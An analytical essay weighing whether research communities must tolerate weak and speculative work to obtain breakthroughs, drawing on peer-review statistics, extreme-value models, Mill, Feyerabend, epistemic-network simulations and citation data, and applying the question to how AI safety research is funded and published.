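# Whether tolerating weak and speculative research leads to rare breakthroughs, and what follows for AI safety research

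## What the claim says and what it is often confused with

Scientific research produces a lot of work that is wrong, careless or impossible to test, and a few results that change a field. A recurring claim in debates on science policy is that a research community has to tolerate weak and speculative work to get the rare breakthroughs, because removing the bad work would also remove some of the best. The claim matters to anyone who awards grants, edits a journal or moderates a forum. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have also taken it up, since much of their field consists of early ideas that nobody yet knows how to check.

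People who make the claim may mean any of three things by it, and these support different policies.

### Noise, faulty filters and productive mistakes

The mildest reading of the claim is that noise is an unavoidable by-product of open inquiry. John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, explained why in an essay for Project Syndicate. A laboratory can now measure a million biological factors in a tiny amount of blood and test each one for a link to a disease. At the customary statistical threshold, which lets through one false alarm in twenty, a million tests of irrelevant factors would yield about 50,000 apparent discoveries. The real ones might number a handful, so most of the findings could be false even if every researcher were careful. Ioannidis sees nothing wrong with circulating a claim that has a 10% or even a 1% chance of being true, provided that readers understand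 how little to rely on it. But his remedy is replication by several independent teams, so accepting that some noise is unavoidable gives no reason to relax standards or stop trying to reduce it.

A second reading is that strict filters lose good work because all filters make errors. A filter here is any step that decides which work gets funded, published or read. People who hold this view often add that the errors mostly go against work that looks unfamiliar. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science as a social system, cites simulations by Thurner and Hanel in which competitive peer review tends toward "selection of the average".

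The boldest reading is that wrong work can itself provoke a discovery. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, applies this idea to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Shimi would not bet on any current proposal but still thinks the field is making progress, because research so often builds on ideas that looked unpromising. A productive mistake is a wrong proposal whose failure teaches others something they can build on. One of Shimi's examples is Copernicus, whose sun-centred model at first predicted the planets' positions less well than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. The example is slightly awkward because Copernicus was right on the main point. His case shows that a good idea can look bad, so filtering out weak research risks rejecting good ideas too.

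*Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, by the economists Franzoni and Stephan (2021), recounts an episode that comes closer. Physicists hunting for neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, sank light detectors into the ice at the South Pole. They then found that their estimate of the depth needed to avoid air bubbles was off by about a kilometre. While looking for a use for the misplaced instrument, they realised that they had built the world's most sensitive supernova detector.

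Imagining a filter that never errs helps separate the versions of the claim. Researchers would still submit plenty of noise, but the filter would reject no good work. The claim that mistakes are productive would still apply, because the filter would reject wrong papers from which somebody could have learned. So evidence that reviewers misjudge papers doesn't support the claim that mistakes are productive, and a count of how much research is bad supports neither that claim nor the claim that good work is lost.

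### Five properties that the word "weak" runs together

Much of the disagreement comes from calling work "weak" or "wild" without saying in what respect. At least five properties are in play, and each can occur without the other four:

- Low-quality work has faults in reasoning, method or checking that a competent reader could find. An example is a trial, run without a control group, of a drug that good trials have already shown to be effective, which concludes that the drug is effective.
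- Speculative work makes claims that run well ahead of the evidence or proof available for them. A careful essay of 1980 giving reasons to believe Fermat's Last Theorem would qualify: the theorem was centuries old and true, and nobody could yet prove it.
- Risky work has widely spread possible outcomes, with a good chance of nothing much and a small chance of a great deal. James Allison stuck with a long-standing line of research on the immune response to cancer after neighbouring approaches had failed and drug companies had lost interest; it led to an approved drug in 2011 and a Nobel Prize in 2018.
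- Novel work does what nobody has done before. The Human Genome Project was the first of its kind, yet its planners already had techniques good enough to guarantee eventual success.
- Wrong work reaches a false conclusion. A well-run repeat of a standard trial will sometimes do so by bad luck in the draw of patients.

The Allison and genome examples come from Franzoni and Stephan, who wrote their paper because science funders were promising to back "risk" without a settled idea of what it was. They break risk into three uncertainties: what a project might find, how likely it is to find it, and how much the finding would be worth. A Cochrane review, which pools existing trials of a medical treatment by a fixed method, has almost no uncertainty of the first two kinds, however useful it turns out to be. They also distinguish risk from danger. Most failed research, they point out, causes no loss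 beyond its cost and leaves the field where it was, with exceptions such as experiments that could hurt patients or threaten society. A body of work with many failures and a few very large successes is usually called high-variance research.

Funders most often confuse risk with novelty. Franzoni (2023), in *Funding risky research*, observes that many risky lines of work are old, and are risky because they have failed so many times. Yin, Wu and Shibayama measured risk and novelty separately and found that they diverge. A false result is also poor evidence of carelessness, though the two are easily confused. Ioannidis followed up 45 of the most-cited clinical findings of a fifteen-year period and reported that even among those from the most robust designs, such as randomised trials, about one in four had turned out wrong or possibly exaggerated within a few years.

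These five often occur together, which is presumably why people confuse them. A claim with little support is more likely to be false, and a reviewer who has only an afternoon often cannot tell whether a paper is strange because its author had an insight or because its author skipped a step in the reasoning.

### Strong-link and weak-link problems

How much bad work matters depends on how individual contributions combine. In a weak-link problem, the overall result depends on the worst contributions. Food safety is an example, because high-quality food does not make up for a poisonous item. Inspectors therefore set a minimum standard and keep out whatever falls below it. In a strong-link problem, the overall result depends on the best contributions, and the worst hardly matter. Music is an example, because listeners play what they love and ignore the rest.

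Both examples are from the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who popularised the terms in a 2023 essay in the newsletter Experimental History, where he argued that science is a strong-link problem. Some problems fit neither type. A reader of the essay replied that some depend on the average, and gave the example of doctors who prescribe common drugs based on many middling studies, where neither the best nor the worst study matters much.

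### Where filters sit and how they fail

Research passes through three filters. Funders decide which projects happen. Journals, conferences and forum moderators decide what appears under their name. Readers then decide what to open, cite and pass on, even where anyone may publish anything. *The median researcher problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues from this last filter that a small group with better judgement can outperform a whole field and the field will mostly fail to notice, because the group's ideas do not spread well outside the group. The argument is based mainly on the author's personal observation of how people share research.

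A filter can accept worthless or wrong work (a false positive) or reject valuable work (a false negative). *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) estimates both error rates for a leading chemistry journal, *Angewandte Chemie International Edition*, using later citations as a stand-in for quality. In 15% of decisions, the editors accepted a paper that did no better than the average rejected one, and in another 15% they rejected a paper that did at least as well as the average accepted one. The other 70% looked correct. Citations measure influence more than truth, so these figures show how well the journal picked papers that chemists would go on to use.

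Bornmann and Daniel also borrow a model from personnel selection that shows the trade-off between accepting poor papers and rejecting good ones. Its inputs are the share of submissions that are good, the share that the journal accepts, and the correlation between reviewers' ratings and actual quality. Suppose the correlation is a moderate 0.5. If 50 of 100 submissions are good and the journal accepts 50, then 67% of the accepted papers are good. The journal accepts roughly 33 good papers and 17 poor ones, and rejects 17 good ones. If instead 80 of the 100 are good and the journal accepts only 30, then 94% of the accepted papers are good and only about two are poor, but the journal rejects some 52 good papers.

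Most of those 52 rejections have little to do with bad judgement. A flawless editor with 80 good papers and room for 30 would still reject 50. When a journal or fund rejects good work, the reason may be a lack of pages or money, which better reviewers would hardly fix.

The harm from a false negative also depends on where it happens. In 2000 the chemistry journal rejected 1,021 of the manuscripts it had sent for review, and 94% of them later appeared in 136 other journals. Rejection there mostly meant delay and a different readership. But a project that no funder supports may never happen, and then it has no citations to count, so the errors that would matter most to the argument are the hardest to observe.

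### AI safety research

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* defines AI safety research as technical work that aims to keep future AI systems from doing large unintended harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, uses a wider definition that includes assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems once they are running, and preparing society for failures and deliberate misuse. Some researchers try to provoke current AI models into bad behaviour, and some analyse the computations inside them. Others work on agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions of things like agency and goals. Arb Research lists 57 outputs under one heading for provoking and attacking models and ten under agent foundations, but its compilers concede that they mostly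 capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that already fits into a paper.

Many people in AI safety call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The explainer *Pre-paradigmatic* defines this as having no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, even though researchers broadly agree on which problems need solving. Two documents from 2026 fit that description. The Singapore group reports a high level of expert agreement on research priorities, while *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced systems, and attributes this to the speed of technical change. For filtering research, agreement on the problems is less useful than agreement on how to solve them. A referee in chemistry can check whether a paper applied a standard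 method properly, but a referee in agent foundations often has no standard method to check against.

AI safety is a small field. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* estimates that there is no more than one safety researcher for every 300 AI researchers and engineers, and that safety made up 3.3% of AI publications in 2023 on a broad definition. Some of the money comes from AI companies, although safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies that Arb Research compares. Outside the companies, philanthropy provides much of the funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (mid-2026) ranks Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, as the biggest funder by far. It usually finds grantees through its own research and seldom through open applications. The Long-Term Future Fund has made smaller grants, of $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and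 new projects. Established groups can draw on several sources at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the research organisation's backers as three philanthropic funders, a university research centre and a fund that an AI industry body supports. A newcomer with an odd idea has fewer funders to apply to, and if one or two large ones misjudge the idea, it may never be funded.

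Safety research on different risks tends to appear in different places. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 at a set of peer-reviewed venues and found 97.1% of them at conferences and journals for machine learning and language processing. Those papers contain almost nothing about the catastrophic risks that the field cites when it explains its purpose to the public. Work on such risks seems to appear largely elsewhere, as preprints and as posts on LessWrong and its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum. There, checking tends to come after publication, if a reader chooses to do it. For example, after Arb Research posted its review on LessWrong, someone from AE Studio, one of the groups it covers, pointed out that several titles in the group's entry looked like a language model had invented them.

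Writers on how much weak work a field should tolerate fall roughly into three camps. The first argue that a field can't get the few results that matter without also getting bad work, and that filtering out the bad work removes the best work too. The second argue that the volume of bad work holds back good work by using up the attention, money and reviewing time it needs. The third think a field should tolerate risk but has no reason to tolerate carelessness.

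## The case for letting weak and speculative work through

The first camp argues that bad ideas do little lasting harm to science. Chemists once explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and phrenologists read people's characters from the bumps on their heads, but neither theory causes problems today. In Experimental History, Mastroianni takes this as a sign that science is a strong-link problem. If bad ideas did lasting harm, he argues, present-day science would be a random mix of the smartest and dumbest ideas in history, but the better explanations have mostly lasted and the worse ones have mostly died out. His claim is about the long run, and he grants that in the meantime bad ideas use up resources, frauds mislead people, and it can take more than a lifetime to find out which ideas are better.

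Mastroianni then turns to gatekeeping, which works by removing the worst. In a weak-link problem, that is worth doing even if some good things are lost too. American food rules keep out a reputedly delicious Sardinian cheese with live maggots in it, but few people would give up food inspection to get it back. In science the balance is reversed. If only the best work counts, rejecting a good paper may do far more harm than rejecting a bad one does good. Mastroianni estimates that peer review takes about 15,000 years of researchers' labour every year, and adds that it doesn't stop bad research very well.

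Mastroianni's remaining premise is that reviewers wrongly reject some kinds of good work more than others, because they are less willing to approve work that is novel, risky or interdisciplinary. If breakthroughs tend to be work of this kind, review filters out a larger share of them than of other good work. The argument would be weaker if reviewers' mistakes were spread evenly. Review that wrongly rejected a tenth of all good work would then reject a tenth of breakthroughs, which might be an acceptable loss for a cleaner literature.

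Mastroianni's evidence for the damage is mostly testimony from Nobel laureates. Peter Higgs, who shared the 2013 physics prize, said that no university would hire him today because he would not seem productive enough. Carol Greider, a 2009 laureate in medicine, doubted that she could have got funding for her prize-winning work in the current climate. But such testimony comes only from people whose work was done. He adds that people will always overrate the problem of terrible studies getting published, because those studies annoy everyone who sees them, and underrate the problem of terrific studies never getting funded, because nobody notices those. That seems right about human attention, but the size of the loss is still unknown.

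Mastroianni also points out that the US government spends about ten times as much on science as it did in 1956, after inflation, yet by several measures discoveries have become less disruptive and research less productive. He blames a generation of weak-link thinking. A reader of Experimental History suggested another plausible explanation, that the system worked well while it was growing, and researchers became cautious once growth stalled and huge numbers of people were competing for scientific careers. If so, looser filters would not remove the competition that made researchers cautious.

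The essay is least convincing on replication. Mastroianni thinks repeating a batch of studies and reporting that only 36% of them hold up is as pointless as walking through a bookshop and reporting that only 36% of the novels are any good. But people find out whether a novel is good by reading it, while someone who reads a study doesn't find out whether it would replicate and may spend two years building on it.

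### What removing the bottom half would change

This argument depends on how research impact varies with quality, which can be shown on a graph with each project's quality on the horizontal axis and its eventual impact on the vertical axis. Most projects are near the middle of the quality range. On a weak-link view, impact rises steadily with quality, or rises early and then flattens, so turning a poor project into an average one gains at least as much as turning an average one into an excellent one. On a strong-link view, impact stays low across most of the quality range and rises sharply at the top.

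Some invented numbers show how lopsided the second picture can be. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that each additional standard deviation of quality (the usual measure of distance from the average) multiplies impact by about 7.4. Then the bottom half of all projects produces 2.3% of the total impact, and the top 1% produces 37%. A filter that removed exactly the bottom half would hardly change what the field achieves. If it also rejected one in sixteen of the top 1%, that mistake would lose as much impact as removing the whole bottom half. Reviewers can judge a project's quality in advance far more easily than its impact, so they tend to put the most effort into screening out weak projects, where the least impact is at stake.

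This is a good argument for leaving the bottom half alone where it costs nothing, as when authors post papers on a website with unlimited space and readers skip them. It doesn't apply as easily to funding, because the bottom half of projects costs about as much to run as the top half. In a strong-link field, if a funder rejects the bottom half and spends the savings on an equal number of projects from the top half, total impact nearly doubles. On a weak-link graph, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 10 and impact equal to quality, the same change would raise total impact by only half. So a perfect filter with a fixed budget is worth more in a strong-link field than in a weak-link one, as long as there are enough good projects to fund.

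The same arithmetic applies to real, imperfect filters. If a funder can afford half of the proposals, choosing by lottery would capture half of the total impact on average. Any review that captures more than half beats the lottery, leaving aside the cost of the review. The strong-link argument against grant review therefore needs a strong version of Mastroianni's premise about unusual work, in which reviewers miss so many of the best proposals that chance would do nearly as well.

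### The best of many tries

The argument so far is based on a fixed supply of research. A second argument is that making more attempts raises the quality of the best one, even if most of the extra attempts are poor. Statisticians can calculate the size of this improvement.

We can model the quality of each piece of work as an independent random draw. If F(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all n draws fall below x is F(x)^n, which determines the expected value of the best draw. For a normal distribution, the best of 10 draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. Going from 10 to 100 draws adds 0.97 standard deviations, but the next 900 draws add only 0.73.

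The comparison here is between a small field of decent work and a field ten times as large with much lower average quality. "Spread" means the standard deviation.

| Field | Pieces of work | Average quality | Spread | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and decent | 100 | 0 | 1 | 2.51 |
| Large, weak and uniform | 1,000 | −2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Large, weak and varied | 1,000 | −2 | 2 | 4.48 |

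The chance that any of the large uniform field's thousand pieces beats 2.51, the small field's expected best, is only about 0.3%. The large varied field has the same low average, but about twelve of its pieces would beat 2.51. The two large fields differ only in spread, and a large field's expected best equals the small field's at a spread of roughly 1.4.

So extra weak work helps only if it also varies widely. A thousand routine papers that take the same shortcut resemble the uniform field, and publishing more of them would barely improve the best result. Proposals that take conflicting approaches to a problem are more likely to resemble the varied one. A reader raised the same problem in Experimental History, complaining that Mastroianni uses "outliers" to mean both better work and weirder work. Weirdness widens the spread in both directions. It helps when the field can tell the successes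 from the failures, keep the successes, and forget the failures.

### What heavy tails add

The normal distribution may also underestimate how often exceptional results occur in science. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a normal distribution. Height is roughly normal, for example, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth or book sales, extreme values are still rare but occur often enough to dominate the total.

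Suppose the chance that a piece of work is worth more than x is one in x squared, so that one piece in 100 is worth more than 10 and one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. The average piece is worth 2. The expected best of 10 pieces is then about 5.7, the best of 100 about 17.8 and the best of 1,000 about 56. Each tenfold increase in volume multiplies the best result by roughly three, whereas under the normal distribution each tenfold increase added less than the one before. Volume can also make up for a poor average. If every piece in the field of 1,000 were worth 2 less, the average piece would be worth nothing, but the best would still be worth about 54, three times the best of an unchanged field of 100.

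Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, generalize this rule to a broad family of distributions. Taking the best of n draws multiplies the scale of the outcome by n to the power ξ, where ξ measures how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0.5, the value that matches the example above, ten times as many draws multiply the scale by about 3.2. At ξ = 0, the scale stays the same, and each tenfold increase in draws adds the same amount to the outcome.

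This is probably the first camp's best mathematical argument, but it assumes that the weak field has the same tail as the good one, shifted down. That might hold for speculative work by capable people, most of which fails for reasons nobody could have foreseen. It is much less plausible for papers whose authors skipped the checking, since whatever makes them weak also limits how good they can get. The argument also assumes that the draws are independent, and a thousand papers that follow one fashion amount to far fewer than a thousand tries.

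### An experiment on the best idea in a group

Girotra and colleagues also tested this way of thinking in the laboratory. They observe that most organisations looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. They argue that the quality of the idea a group picks as its best depends on how many ideas it produces, how good they are on average, how much they vary, and how well the group can tell the good from the bad.

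They recruited 44 students from a product design course at the University of Pennsylvania and put them in groups of four. The groups had half an hour to think of products that a maker of sports equipment or of dormitory furnishings could sell to students. Each student worked in two ways. In one, the group worked together for the whole half hour. In the other, which the researchers call the hybrid, members worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. The students came up with 443 ideas. A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of each from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings per idea, and 88 potential customers rated how likely they would be to buy the product.

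Hybrid groups produced about 28 ideas in the half hour, compared with about 12 for groups that stayed together. The average hybrid idea was slightly better, at 4.79 against 4.52 for commercial value, but the gap was three times as large among each group's top five ideas, at 6.03 against 5.18. Comparing only the averages would therefore badly underrate the hybrid. The spread of quality did not differ clearly between the arrangements, so most of the extra advantage at the top presumably came from the larger number of ideas. When the groups picked their own five favourites, however, the hybrid's lead in commercial value disappeared, because neither kind of group was very good at recognising its best ideas.

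Another result bears on the claim that mistakes are productive. The researchers had judges score how closely each idea resembled the one before it. Ideas that built on a predecessor were no better than the rest, and in one analysis they were worse, although advocates of brainstorming say that people improve on each other's suggestions.

The experiment supports the general model, in which the number of attempts strongly affects how good the best result is. It is weaker support for tolerating bad work, because the arrangement that produced more ideas also produced better ones on average. No group had to make the trade that the first camp recommends, accepting a lower average in exchange for more attempts. The task, half an hour of thinking about gym equipment, also differs greatly from a research programme, where a single attempt may take years.

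### Mill and Feyerabend on wrong ideas

The arguments so far treat each piece of research as a separate gamble that will probably produce nothing of value. An older tradition holds that even mistaken research is useful, because wrong views help people understand the right one.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of this argument in the second chapter of *On Liberty*, published in 1859. He argues that an opinion people want to silence may be true, and that those who silence it because they are sure it is false assume they cannot be mistaken. If the opinion is false, silencing it still deprives everyone of the clearer understanding of truth that comes from "its collision with error". Mill thinks people are entitled to rely on a belief only if others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. Even Newton's physics, he writes, would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed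 to question it.

Mill applies the second half of the argument to science as well as to politics and religion. He says some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as a sun that circles the earth or phlogiston in place of oxygen. Until people know why the rival explanation fails, they don't understand the grounds for their own. He makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks all the argument is on one side and a student loses nothing by never hearing a theorem denied.

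Mill was arguing against coercion by governments and public opinion. A journal that rejects a paper doesn't silence its author in his sense, and nothing in the chapter obliges anyone to fund research they think is mistaken. He also wanted people to hear the opposing case in its most persuasive form, from someone who believes it and does their utmost to defend it. That is a much stronger reason to hear an able defender of a wrong theory than to publish a paper that is wrong because its author didn't check the calculations.

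The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that scientists should develop more theories that conflict with the accepted one, because some evidence against a theory can be found only with the help of a rival. His standard example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. The jitter conflicts with the older theory of heat, but physicists could establish this only after using the rival theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, to work out what to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* describes him as asking for more tolerance toward new proposals, especially unorthodox approaches to quantum theory such as David Bohm's.

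Feyerabend (1993), in *Against Method*, adds cases of successful theories that a strict referee would have rejected. Newton held that light consists of very thin rays. Since a mirror's surface is rough compared with the width of a ray, the theory implied that a mirror should look like a wall. Newton knew this and saved the theory by supposing that some power spread evenly over the surface reflects the light. When quantum physicists later got infinite answers from their calculations, they replaced them with the observed values. This looked like cheating, but it became the basis of a theory that makes extraordinarily accurate predictions. Feyerabend concludes that a view that looks hopelessly wrong from a distance "may contain excellent ingredients" that people who follow strict rules of method will never find.

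Feyerabend's historical examples count against rejecting a theory because it conflicts with some of the evidence, which is a reason to be patient with speculative work. Newton, for instance, understood exactly where his theory failed and kept working on it. The examples don't support abandoning all standards, which is how people sometimes read Feyerabend's best-known slogan, "anything goes". In the preface he disowns the slogan as a principle and calls it the cry of a rationalist who has taken a closer look at history. Like all such lists, though, his is selective. He picked theories that turned out well and left out those that had equally glaring defects and deserved to fail.

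### Communities that settle too early

Mill and Feyerabend both assume that a community can drop a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model that shows how this can happen even when every researcher behaves sensibly.

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. At first, they put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on whichever treatment looks better to them, so the two above 50% test the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results by bad luck, which happens 16% of the time. When all four pool their findings, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so they all work on the old treatment. They already understand that treatment well, and working on it teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover the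 mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each set-up 10,000 times. In some groups every researcher saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Zollman also tried every possible pattern of connections among up to six researchers, and sparser networks were again generally more reliable but slower. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck with a treatment discourages a few people, while others who haven't heard about it keep trying that treatment.

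Stomach ulcers are a similar case. Doctors had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century. In 1954 a prominent specialist examined samples from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings had come from contamination. But he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. The study was careful and convincing, and hardly anyone pursued the idea for some twenty years. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacteria cause most ulcers.

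A research community can keep an unpromising option alive by restricting communication or by having researchers who are hard to persuade. When Zollman gave researchers very strong initial opinions in later simulations, well-connected groups became the most reliable, because their members kept testing their favoured option while still hearing about all the results. Stubborn researchers who were poorly informed did badly because they kept disagreeing and never settled on the right answer. Transient diversity helps in these models, where a spread of approaches lasts long enough to give each a fair trial before researchers agree.

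Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations under a much wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that the benefit of isolation was fragile. In Zollman's version the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is hard to detect. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51% cut the ring's advantage to less than two percentage points. At 52.5% the advantage vanished. Isolation also did little for larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group got the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group 20.

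Keeping researchers apart therefore helps only when a problem is unusually hard to learn about, that is, when there are few researchers, each batch of data is small and the options are nearly equal in merit. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw isolation reduce accuracy in this model, but outside that narrow range it wasted time. They are reluctant to say which real communities fall inside the range, because the model leaves out so much, and they think people should worry about the effect somewhat less than before.

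Transient diversity held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues report that it mattered in all the models they discuss, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions, from individual stubbornness to noisy communication, work by increasing it. This gives the first camp a reason to protect approaches that currently look unpromising, but not careless work. The researchers in Zollman's model all run honest trials, report them accurately and draw the correct inferences, and they go wrong because they have too little data. Well-connected groups were more likely to settle on the wrong treatment when the batches of data were smaller. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore suggest that some researchers keep testing the less popular option, and that the community demand more data before it accepts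 or abandons a theory. Neither remedy requires anyone to ignore good evidence.

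## The case for filtering, and whether a flood of papers buries the good ones

Advocates of filtering reject the assumption behind tolerance that people can easily ignore bad work. Somebody has to look at a paper before deciding to ignore it, and researchers have limited time to read. Weak papers can therefore take attention from good ones, even though nobody rejected the good ones. This loss is usually called crowding out.

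Suppose a researcher has time to read 50 papers a year in full and picks them by skimming abstracts, a method that lets through 80% of good papers and 20% of weak ones. If the field produces 100 good papers and 100 weak ones, 80 good and 20 weak papers pass the skim, so about 40 of the 50 the researcher reads are good. If the number of weak papers grows to 900 and nothing else changes, 80 good and 180 weak papers pass, and only about 15 of the 50 are good. The researcher reads fewer good papers even though their judgement is no worse and no editor has rejected anything. They also have to skim 1,000 abstracts instead of 200.

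This complicates the calculation about the best of many tries, because a field benefits from the best of 1,000 draws only if someone notices it. But a field has many readers, and they tell each other what they find. If a hundred researchers skimmed the papers independently and each picked at random from those that survived the skim, together they would miss almost no good paper. So crowding out should do the most harm where only a few people look, as on a team of moderators, or where everyone looks in the same place.

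### Average papers and neglected checking

Many people who use research, such as doctors prescribing common drugs, depend on the quality of the average paper. They usually can't tell whether a given paper is sound, so the share of sound papers matters most to them.

An audit of references gives some idea of how that share is changing. Columbia University researchers checked 2.5 million biomedical papers for citations of works that don't exist, and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first seven weeks of 2026 one in 277, The Next Web reported. The researchers blame AI writing tools. Even at the latest rate, more than 99% of papers have no invented references, so the direct danger to a reader is small. But authors can catch an invented reference by looking it up, so a paper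 that contains one has probably had little checking of other kinds.

Advocates of filtering also doubt that science corrects itself as reliably as the tolerant view needs. Mastroianni expects better explanations to win in the long run, but this happens only if somebody tests them, and *Below the Surface* argues that researchers have almost stopped doing so. Funders want novelty, and replications are extremely rare in the social sciences and uncommon even in medicine. Pawel Sobkowicz, who wrote the paper, asked funding agencies how many of their projects had failed to deliver the promised breakthroughs. They typically answered "none" or said that they don't provide such information. Researchers can't build on failures that nobody records, which is a problem for the view that mistakes are productive.

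Careless methods can also spread. Sobkowicz cites an evolutionary model by Smaldino and McElreath in which institutions reward researchers for the number of papers they publish. Sloppy methods produce papers faster, so the researchers who use them succeed and pass them on, even though nobody is cheating. If real science works this way, bad papers affect who gets hired and what the next generation learns. This is a better reply to Mastroianni than the complaint that bad papers clutter the literature. But it is an argument for paying people to check results and for hiring on something other than paper counts, neither of which a journal would achieve by rejecting more papers.

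### How a large field might stall

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) is the largest test of crowding out. It proposes two ways that a large number of papers could slow a field's progress.

One is overload. When too many papers appear, reviewers and readers can no longer consider each idea on its merits, so they understand it by relating it to famous papers they already know. An idea that fits none of those papers is less likely to get published, read or cited. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of a famous paper, which gives that paper another citation, and they avoid ideas too strange to present that way.

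The other is interference between new ideas, which Chu and Evans explain with a model of a sandpile. If grains drop slowly enough for the pile to settle after each one, the pile eventually reaches a state in which a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole surface. If the grains drop quickly, many small avalanches run into each other and none gets far. A new idea normally spreads in a similar way, as people find it in the references of a paper, cite it, and so lead others to it. When ideas arrive too fast, each may gain a small following without any of them reaching the whole field, even if all of them are good.

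Chu and Evans looked for these effects in the Web of Science, a citation database, using 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. They treated each subject in each year as one observation and examined how citation patterns varied with the number of papers published in the subject that year.

Part of the analysis uses a measure of disruption, which depends on how later authors cite a paper. If most of them cite it without citing the earlier works in its reference list, it seems to have replaced those works and scores above zero. If most cite it together with those works, it seems to have extended them and scores below zero.

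| Estimate | Field with 1,000 papers a year | Field with 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to enter the top 0.1% by citations (papers from 1980) | 9 years | Less than 1 year |
| Share of new papers with a disruption score above zero | 49% | 13% |
| Share of new papers in the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 0.6% |

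A correlation of 1 would mean that the 50 most-cited papers kept the same order from year to year. The order changes a lot in small fields but barely moves in the largest. A successful paper in a small field typically climbs for years as readers come across it. In the largest fields, the few papers that reach the top get there almost at once, so a good idea that starts out obscure seems to have little chance of rising slowly.

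Citations also become more concentrated as a field grows. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations and the bottom half 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half slightly more than 20%. In fields of that size, the most-cited papers receive on average as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% receive about 17% fewer.

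### What the citation data can support

The share of disruptive papers can fall while their number rises. Chu and Evans estimate that 3.6% of papers are highly disruptive in fields that publish 10,000 a year. Multiplying their estimated share for each field size by the number of papers gives about 88 highly disruptive papers a year in a field of 1,000, about 360 in a field of 10,000 and about 600 in a field of 100,000. On these estimates, the largest fields publish a hundred times as many papers as the smallest but only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Chu and Evans warn of stagnation, but this looks more like steeply diminishing returns.

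They also measure the volume of papers, not their quality. Their data don't distinguish a field that publishes 100,000 careful papers a year from one that publishes 20,000 careful papers and 80,000 careless ones, and both of their mechanisms would operate in either field. So the results don't show that bad papers in particular bury good ones. They support removing or avoiding bad papers only to the extent that this leaves people with fewer papers to get through.

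Chu and Evans also cannot rule out other causes, as they acknowledge. Fields usually grow as they age, and an old field may have settled on a few classic papers because those papers were fruitful. The classics could even be why the field grew. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* separates size from age by comparing each subject with itself and allowing for the calendar year. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the table would raise the correlation by about 0.18, little more than a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Size still matters, but much less than the headline comparison suggests.

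Chance may explain some of what remains. In a small field, even a top-50 paper may collect only a handful of citations a year, so a few more or fewer will move it up or down the list. In a large field the counts are higher and chance matters less, so the list would look steadier even if readers behaved the same way. It is harder to explain by chance why, within the largest fields, the top papers keep their citations while the papers just below them do not.

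The supplement also has some evidence that individual authors change their citing habits as their field grows. In electrical engineering, when the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1% of papers. The size of the field when an author started out made much less difference than its size when the author was writing. The effect is modest, but this pattern fits the idea that overloaded readers fall back on famous work better than the idea that newer generations cite differently.

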